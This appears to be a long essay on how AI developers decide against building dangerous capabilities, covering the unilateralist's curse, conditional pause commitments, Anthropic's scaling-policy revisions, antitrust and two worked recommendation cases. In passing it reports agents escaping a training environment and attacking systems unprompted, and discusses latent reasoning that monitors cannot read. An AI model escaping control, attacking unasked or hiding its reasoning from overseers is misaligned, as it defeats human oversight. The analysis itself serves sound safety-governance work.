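Dangerous projects can go ahead even if nobody is racing and every developer wants only the common good. Suppose that a capability is too dangerous to build, and that each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them builds it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a guide for students, gives the example of twenty-four people who decide against a risky project and a twenty-fifth who goes ahead. With twenty-five developers and the same 10% error rate, the chance that somebody builds is 93%.

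Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each agent's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus a random error. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic agent decides whether the project happens. They compare this with an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. If the project's true value is below zero by the size of a typical error, there is about an even chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead.

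The curse partly supports the objection, because it is a reason to expect that somebody will build the capability. But it should also make a company more cautious about being the one to do so. If competitors have considered a project and turned it down, a company that judges it safe should ask whether its own assessment is the most mistaken.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution makes sense in a simple case. If only one agent can start the project, it should act whenever its estimate of the project's value is above zero. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, measured in units of the typical error, and with four the threshold rises to 1. They also suggest that agents share their evidence before anyone acts, although for some dangerous projects sharing it would spread the danger.

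Unlike the agents in this model, real AI companies profit from building, which probably pushes their estimates upward. They also use similar tests and hire from one another, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If all five developers always made the same mistake, the chance that somebody builds would be 10% instead of 41%, but if one built, all five would.

Deferring to the majority also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. People who ignored a consensus have made many valuable discoveries. The advice is most convincing for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, because a single mistaken developer can then cause permanent harm.

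The same arithmetic makes cooperation fragile. Bostrom and colleagues note that when a plan needs everyone's participation, one agent can spoil it, much as one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If five developers promise to stop, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to resume, the chance that all five keep the promise is about 59%.

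## Promises to stop that depend on competitors

In a conditional commitment, a company promises to stop or hold if its competitors do the same, and stays free to build if they don't. A safety team can propose one when an executive says that a competitor will build the capability anyway. The executive is treating the competitor's decision as fixed, and the commitment is an attempt to change it. Proposing it also helps the team find out how seriously the executive means the objection, because someone whose only reason to build is the competitor should be willing to make the promise.

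### Why the promise can work

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either build a dangerous capability or stop work on it. The table gives invented scores for how much each developer values each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B would both rather stop together than build together. But if B stops, A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping, and if B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to stop regardless of what B does, B builds and A gets 0.

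Now suppose A makes a believable promise to do whatever B does. B can no longer build alone. It has to choose between both stopping, which is worth 3 to it, and both building, which is worth 1, so it stops. A risks little, because if B builds, A builds too.

The trouble is that once B has stopped, A would gain by secretly starting again. Suppose the scores are monthly, the arrangement should last 12 months, and each developer resumes building as soon as it catches the other. A developer that cheats for d months before the other finds out gets 4 in each of those months and 1 in each later month. By keeping its promise it would get 3 every month, or 36 in total. Cheating pays if

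4d + (12 − d) > 36

which means that the cheat has to stay hidden for more than eight months. That may sound hard to do, but a secret lead in AI could be worth far more than 4, especially if the new model helps to build the next one. If building alone is worth 10 a month, cheating pays once it stays hidden for about 2.7 months. The promise is therefore stable only if someone can detect a hidden training run within weeks.

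Such a promise also weakens as a known end date approaches, because less time remains to punish a developer that cheats. With the original scores and three months left, two months of hidden cheating are enough for a developer to break even. A hold that ends when the developers meet a stated condition avoids some of this problem.

Some developers may not be tempted to cheat. If A thinks the capability is so dangerous that building it alone is worth only 2, compared with 3 for a joint stop, neither side gains by breaking the joint stop. But neither wants to stop alone, so both may keep building out of mistrust. If p is the chance that B stops, A expects 3p from stopping and 2p + (1 − p) from building, so it should stop if p is above one half. Verification still helps these developers because it gives each a reason to believe the other will stop.

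Badly worded promises can fail even between honest companies. If each promises to stop only after the other has stopped, both can keep building without breaking their word. The promises need to name a date, or an event both can see, when both will stop.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access that employees have, could verify that a company had stopped a training run without revealing how it trains its models. Amodei has proposed that companies accept such evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, advocated similar steps across the industry.

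### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has gone further than any other developer in writing promises to stop that depend on competitors, and it withdrew a stronger promise when it did so. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

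Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. They published it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but speak only for themselves. The 2023 exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

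| Version | In force from | What it changed about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Implied a pause if safeguards weren't ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the pledge but widened the exception to cover less careful competitors |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pledge and added promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic could also pause in other circumstances |
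| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the definition of the models to which the main promises apply |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

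In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that a stronger model was available before they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuaded few people.

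Anthropic said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report from RAND, a research organization, which found that stopping the most capable governments from stealing model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have redefined its higher safety levels to make them easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

### What makes Anthropic delay

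The table gives the promises that replaced the pledge, from Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. | To require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, as long as necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
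| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

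Both promises to delay depend on what Anthropic means by "highly capable". A model qualifies if it takes the company past its threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could speed up, probably because of automation, to at least twice both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. In that case, the trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

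In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not count under the second route if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. A model that could help someone design a virus doesn't trigger either delay unless it also crosses the research threshold. For biological weapons, Anthropic instead promises to keep certain safeguards whatever competitors do.

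Anthropic decides for itself whether any of this has happened. Its chief executive, Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions about risk and about what to build or deploy. The officer also interprets the policy when its wording is unclear. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, usually learn of these decisions afterward. Nobody outside the company can order a delay. The Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk report, and Anthropic must arrange one if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

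Neither promise to delay covers a competitor that is close behind and careless, which is the case people have in mind when they say someone else will build it anyway. The second promise applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong safety arguments, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. The first promise ends when Anthropic loses its lead, even if the danger remains. Competitors are close now, so that delay might be short.

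The appendix gives competitors some indirect reason to stop. If all of them verifiably stopped, Anthropic would have clear evidence of a lead. If it also had a highly capable model, it would then have to delay until it could make a strong case for safety. Competitors could more easily rely on a direct promise from Anthropic to stop when they all stop.

### Whether the promise can always be escaped

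Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought heavy criticism. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own rules without publishing more about their risks in return. By then, eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's.

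They became more favorable to dropping the pledge after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which by its own reasoning would have left it behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge openly and publish regular reports on the risks. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant a pause.

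Williams and Freund's case is persuasive about honesty but less so about restraint. Under the old policy, the default was strong protection, and Anthropic would have had to justify any weakening. Now the default is weaker, and Anthropic must do more only if somebody shows that competitors are behaving well or that Anthropic is well ahead. Williams and Freund describe this reversal themselves, and it shifts the burden of proof from those who want to build to those who want to wait.

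Critics reply that a company can always escape a promise it wrote, interprets and can amend. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and three of them changed the policy's threshold for automated research. The board can approve a new version after consulting the Trust. Some readers who had believed the 2023 pledge was binding told the company, in effect, that they would trust its next pledge less.

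In its defense, Anthropic publishes each change and says it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Its six-week delay in November apparently had nothing to do with Appendix A, which suggests the appendix is a poor guide to what the company will do. But outsiders can't base plans on restraint that the company has never promised.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), objects to making a promise to stop depend on competitors. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticized Alexander's argument.

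Häggström's principle is hard to reject if a company could delay the catastrophe by stopping alone. Amodei doubts that it could, because he expects less careful developers to take the lead. The two therefore disagree at least partly about how much difference stopping alone would make, which a company can try to estimate. A conditional promise is most useful to those who are unsure which of them is right.

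### Similar clauses at other companies

A clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework works in the opposite direction from Appendix A. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

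The duty to announce the change is valuable because employees and journalists would know when OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI decides whether each condition is met, and "stronger than the other developer's" is an easy standard if the other developer has almost no safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so a team that wants to rely on the clause should check whether it is still there.

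Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that some measures lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. Waiting for others is reasonable for protection against theft, since a thief who can't get DeepMind's weights may steal a similar model elsewhere. It is much less reasonable for preventing a company's own agents from breaking into other people's computers, because those break-ins do harm whether or not competitors prevent theirs.

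Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with competitors. Under its "uniquely enable" condition, a competitor's release could end Meta's duty to stop without the company having to invoke an exception or announce anything.

### How small additions of risk accumulate

All these clauses rely to some extent on marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what is already available from others. This comparison is sometimes right, because a company that withholds its model prevents very little misuse if anyone can download an equally capable one with no safeguards. A safety team should then check that the other model is as good at the dangerous task, and that its developer can no longer withdraw it.

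The danger comes when every developer reasons this way. Suppose each company may release a model if it raises the existing level of risk by no more than 10%. Five companies each release two models a year, which makes ten releases. After a year the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

and after two years by a factor of about 6.7. Every company has followed its rule, because each new release becomes part of the background against which the next company measures its own. Parfit's two gunmen could make the same excuse, since each bullet added nothing to the other.

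If a company measures a model's added risk against a fixed baseline, the risk doesn't appear smaller after a competitor releases a similar model. OpenAI's baseline for "net new" harm is the tools available in about 2021. For its threshold on new biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team could do without a rare expert it would have needed if it had, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.

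Anthropic's procedures also restrict its use of marginal-risk arguments, meaning claims that its model would add little to the risk competitors already create. If it considers the industry's total risk high and uses such an argument to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the argument played a major part in the decision. The company has said it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. A safety team at another company could ask for the same rules, because these require executives to state the total risk before explaining how small their own share is.

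### Moves toward joint limits in 2026

A company can't limit the total on its own, and in 2026 many people inside the industry began asking for limits that would apply to everyone. The employees' petition "Pacing the Frontier" involved 1,134 staff in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

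OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

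Monitorability is a sensible place to start because so many other safeguards depend on it. But it is an awkward choice for OpenAI, which had released Astra two months earlier despite a substantial loss of monitorability. The company also didn't specify a level for the first limit, who would check that developers comply, or a penalty for those who don't. Those details would make the promise in the payoff table stable. Without them, competitors know what OpenAI would like but have little reason to believe that anyone else will hold back.

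OpenAI has held back alone before. It says it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a sealed training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". The company evidently could bear that burden for a while, but its complaint is fair, and shared rules would spread the burden more evenly.

Developers would also need a common way to measure progress. OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new and transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. He did not propose that range as a limit, but he suggested that developers agree on one and not go past it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

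Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies can't simply compare their scores. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If the first divides the passage into 500 tokens and the second into 650, their average errors per token are 2 and about 1.5. The second model would seem closer to the limit although it is no better. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference, but someone would still have to choose the test passages and make sure that no developer had trained on them. Pachocki's plan would also use other measurements, which might help.

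### The antitrust problem

Joint limits may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to hold back products is a standard example. The payoff table would look much the same if A and B were steel companies agreeing to produce less. But a steel cartel hurts customers, while an agreement not to build a dangerous capability may benefit the public.

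Courts have not been very receptive to that distinction. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Even a public offer can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only major competitor to end a price war, and Valassis settled. An executive should therefore speak to a lawyer before announcing that the company will stop if a named competitor does.

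AI developers already face legal risk from appearing to coordinate a slowdown. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

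The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer for companies to exchange test results or agree on how to measure monitorability. It would probably help less with a promise to delay a product, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A company runs little antitrust risk if it delays without any understanding with its competitors, or because a law requires it.

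### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Amodei's latest proposal includes a small step by Anthropic and a larger one for everybody. Lotz reports that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. The wait doesn't depend on competitors, and Anthropic can still use the new model for other work during it, such as safety research.

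Two weeks gives Anthropic more time to notice problems than the 24-hour review it gave Mythos Preview, whose most worrying behavior appeared only later. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

By law, Amodei would like every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Häggström, who quotes both proposals, finds the voluntary one almost laughably small. He supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could still stop its AI, and that nothing else advances during each wait. The delays then add up to

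6 × 14 = 84 days

or less than three months. On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add between 360 and 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Both totals are generous, since research would continue during each wait, and Häggström thinks six generations may be a large overestimate.

The gap between the two figures roughly measures how much Amodei thinks competition limits what Anthropic can do alone. A law would do much of what a conditional promise is meant to do, because every developer it covered would have to wait, and an agency could check compliance and punish violations. He also wants Congress to let states set stricter rules in most areas. An American law would not bind developers in China, so Amodei proposes talks with China on AI safety while the United States keeps its export controls. So far, he cites steps by the White House toward a hotline for reporting incidents.

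## Writing the recommendation and getting it decided

Until a law makes every developer wait, a safety team has to persuade its own company. It should make its case in writing, because if it only presents its advice in a meeting, people can later disagree about what it said, and the next team can't learn from it.

The safety case discussed earlier, a structured argument that a system is safe, is a good model for the document. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. A recommendation against building explains why nobody could yet write a convincing safety case for the finished system.

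*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI has moved toward this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls a full safety case an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

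### Who has to prove what

Some companies let a project continue until the safety team shows that the capability is dangerous, while others stop work until the project's backers can rule out the danger. There is usually little evidence before a capability is built, so this choice alone can determine whether it gets built.

OpenAI put the burden of proof on the project in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was already assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, also describes treating models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had.

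METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that are still behind the leaders, explains how a developer might rule out a dangerous ability. The developer picks a task that any model with the ability should be able to do, then tries hard to get its own model to do it, including by fine-tuning. If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the ability. If the developer can't rule the ability out, it must add the required safeguards or halt. Before training a larger version of its leading model, the developer must also produce a safety case, based partly on trends in earlier results, and get a third party to approve it.

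Waiting for proof of danger is risky. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

But a company can't rule out every imaginable danger, and the task gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

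How much proof to ask for should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the capability is dangerous, C the cost of declining something that would have been safe, and D the cost of building something dangerous. Declining is the better choice when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + D)

If building a dangerous capability would be as bad as forgoing a safe one, the team needs to show that danger is more likely than not. If it would be 99 times as bad, the team only needs to show that the chance of danger is above 1%, so the project would almost have to rule danger out.

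A workable rule is to divide the burden of proof between the safety team and the project's backers. The team first describes a path to severe harm that relevant experts consider more than a remote possibility. The backers then have to show that they can block that path.

### What goes into the document

The document has ten parts, and the burden of proof is different for each.

| Part | Evidence that is enough | Who supplies it |
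|---|---|---|
| The capability and what would have to stop | A list of data, training tasks, features or design choices that an engineer could act on | Safety team |
| The path to harm | Every step from the capability to the injury, with a precedent or an expert's support for the weakest step | Safety team |
| Severity and reversibility | A rough number of people harmed, and what anyone could do for them afterward | Safety team for severity; project for any claim that people could undo the harm |
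| Why safeguards fall short | Tests of all the layers together, or the lack of any known test | Project, once the path is believable |
| Safer ways to the same benefit | A comparison with at least one narrower version | Safety team names the options; project explains why they won't do |
| What is lost by not building | An estimate of who would benefit and by how much | Project |
| The effect of competitors | Named products with dates, tested on this particular capability | Whoever cites the competitors |
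| Confidence and what would change it | A probability or range, and a result that would reverse the advice | Safety team |
| The action asked for | One decision, and the name of the person who would carry it out | Safety team |
| When to reopen the question | A date, and an event that both sides would recognize | Safety team proposes; the person deciding confirms |

Project staff should write the part about lost benefits because they know those benefits best. A safety team that writes it alone will probably understate the loss, and executives who notice will trust the rest of the document less.

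When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its governance framework, it records the foreseeable conditions in which its justification might stop holding. A recommendation against building a capability should do the same. If no result could change the team's mind, the team should say that its recommendation is a matter of principle.

The recommended action should be no broader than the danger requires. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so an adviser who wants to stop a whole project has to explain why stopping part of it would not be enough.

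Someone outside the team should then argue against the draft. OpenAI's September guidelines include a similar step for safety cases. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) writes that a colleague looks for holes in the argument and sets them out in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. For a recommendation against building, the dissenter would make the best case for going ahead.

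### Voice cloning from a few seconds of audio

Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant wants to let users upload five seconds of anyone's speech and hear any text read in that voice. The product team expects the users to include audiobook narrators, film dubbers and people who are losing their speech.

Larger companies have held this capability back. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, but Microsoft did not release it. They presented a more lifelike version in 2024, and Microsoft said it had no plans to put it in a product. OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second recording, in March 2024. It gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent. Both companies later offered custom voices to approved customers who supply a recording of the speaker giving consent.

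Meanwhile other companies, such as ElevenLabs, sold voice cloning to the general public. Consumer Reports examined six products in March 2025 and found that four had no effective check on whether the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Anyone can also download a model. Resemble AI published the weights of one called Chatterbox in May 2025, and Alibaba published one in January 2026 that needs only three seconds of speech. Microsoft published a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. It withdrew the model within weeks because people were using it in ways the company had not intended, but others already had copies.

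The safety team begins its document with the work that would stop: the upload feature and the training that teaches the model to copy new speakers. The assistant's ready-made voices could stay. The team also warns that the ability might appear anyway. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI added a classifier to block this.

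It is easy to show how voice cloning could cause harm. A criminal could clone a voice from a social media clip and phone the speaker's parents to ask for money. In a political precedent from January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Such fraud can ruin a family, but it is unlikely to kill thousands of people at once. The company could switch the feature off within hours, though some victims would never get their money back.

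As a safeguard, the product team suggests having the speaker read a random sentence aloud and using software to compare the recording with the uploaded clip. A criminal could fake the recording with another company's cloning tool, but someone with a tool that good would have little need for this one.

The consent check is also a safer way to get most of the benefit, since narrators and actors can easily read a sentence aloud. But it would exclude patients who have already lost their speech. In one trial of Voice Engine, doctors recreated the voice of one such young patient from a video she had made for a school project. The company could let clinics vouch for these patients.

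If the company declined altogether, most customers would buy from a competitor, so the main loss would be the company's sales. The evidence about competitors is unusually strong because the team can name products on sale and released weights that nobody can withdraw. In terms of the earlier formula, building the capability would make it available almost no sooner.

The team recommends building the version with the consent check, running it only on the company's servers, and never publishing the weights. It is about 95% confident that a criminal turned away by this product would soon find another. It would reconsider if new laws took products with weaker safeguards off the market, or if outside testers regularly got past the consent check. The team will revisit the question six months after launch, or earlier if investigators trace a fraud to the product.

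The evidence about competitors was decisive in this case. A few years earlier, when a criminal could not easily have found another tool, the team might have recommended against building the capability. It still insists on consent because copying someone's voice without permission wrongs that person, no matter how many other companies allow it.

### A cheaper model whose reasoning people can't read

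In the other invented proposal, a research group wants to pretrain the company's next frontier agent with latent reasoning. The company spends $500 million a year running its current agents, and the group expects the new design to cut this by 40%, or $200 million.

The safety team would stop the pretraining of any frontier-scale agent that uses the design. It would let researchers continue with small models, because otherwise nobody would learn how to interpret them.

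The path to harm is indirect, so the team has to show both that the agent might do something harmful and that unreadable reasoning would keep people from noticing in time. The Hugging Face break-in supports both points. Nobody had told the agents to attack, and their written reasoning helped people reconstruct what they had done.

The severity of the harm would depend on the agent's other abilities. A translation program with hidden reasoning could do little damage, but this agent would write and run code throughout the company. Engineers could retire the agent itself, but abandoning the design would be much harder once later models and tools depended on it.

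The research group proposes to monitor the agent's actions and to train another model to translate its internal numbers into words. Nobody has shown that such a translator can catch a highly capable model that is hiding something. Without readable reasoning, a company would also lose much of the evidence it needs to place a model in a lower risk tier. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, which it still calls exploratory. A model reaches the middle tier if it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. It reaches the top tier if it far exceeds human experts and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control.

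A smaller model that writes out its reasoning is a safer way to save money. It would cut costs by 25%, or $125 million a year, so declining the new design would cost the company $75 million a year rather than $200 million. Customers would pay somewhat more than they might have with the new design.

Suppose the team puts the chance of a serious hidden failure in the first year at 5%. By the formula above, declining is the better choice if that failure would cost more than

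(0.95 / 0.05) × $75 million ≈ $1.4 billion

One major cyberattack could cost that much. The estimate is crude, and executives may be tempted to choose a smaller figure for the damage because the company would keep the savings while others bore much of the harm.

The research group says a competitor will soon use the same design, and the safety team asks which one. Davies and Bearman had found no confirmed case of the design in a frontier model, and OpenAI's researchers said they had kept Astra's reasoning legible. The company might therefore be the first to use it, and other developers could cite its example. The team suggests a conditional commitment, in which the company publicly promises not to use the design as long as its main competitors don't.

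The team recommends against building the agent. It is only moderately confident that the agent would be dangerous, but very confident that nobody can currently check. Calling this a hold would be misleading, because nobody knows how to build the translator that would end it. The team will reconsider after 12 months, or when outside testers show that a translator can find hidden goals that researchers have deliberately trained into models of similar ability. It will also reconsider if a competitor launches, though that would not be evidence that the design is safe.

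The deciding factor in this case was that nobody could verify the safeguards. If a translator passed the test, the savings might well justify the agent. The consent check for voice cloning was also imperfect, but that mattered much less because a criminal who could defeat it already had another tool.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives the formal advice. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to accept the recommendation, and can act without the group. The OpenAI framework says the group can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

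The September guidelines give safety staff a better chance of stopping a training run. Bu reports that the senior leaders who review a safety case include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them can veto the run. A worried team therefore needs to persuade only one of them. The senior leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

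The reviewers are still senior employees with a stake in the company's success. The guidelines also cover reinforcement learning, which starts after the company has chosen the architecture. A team that objects to unreadable reasoning would have to do so earlier and could not count on this veto.

At Anthropic, the team mainly needs to persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision about risk with the chief executive. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which could be valuable because a promise to a large customer can commit the company to building a capability long before anyone trains it.

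Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over a project. It receives regular briefings and must approve any outside reviewers of a risk report, but it has no general veto. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), employees who think the company has broken the policy can report anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, so colleagues could notice if a team's warning was missing.

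At Google DeepMind, it is harder to tell who would decide. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, quotes the company's rule for models that reach an alert threshold: the response plan goes to bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council for review and approval. The comparison gives no order of authority among them. A DeepMind team should find out which council would hear its case before a case arises, because a project's backers could otherwise try to choose the most sympathetic one.

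Outsiders are also beginning to work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, and two organizations that study the inner workings of models, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so their findings could support or undermine a recommendation. METR's template would give an outside organization more power, since a developer could not scale up without that organization's approval.

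### What outside rules add

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a decision about whether to continue. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, a signatory has to define in advance which risks it would accept, with a margin for error. It may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026.

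A company writes its own criteria, so a careless company can accept a great deal of risk. But the step requires someone to make a decision and give reasons. OpenAI's written justification draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, so a safety team can ask the group to attach the team's objection to the justification.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, but they don't need proof. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally and give the person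 who made the report monthly updates.

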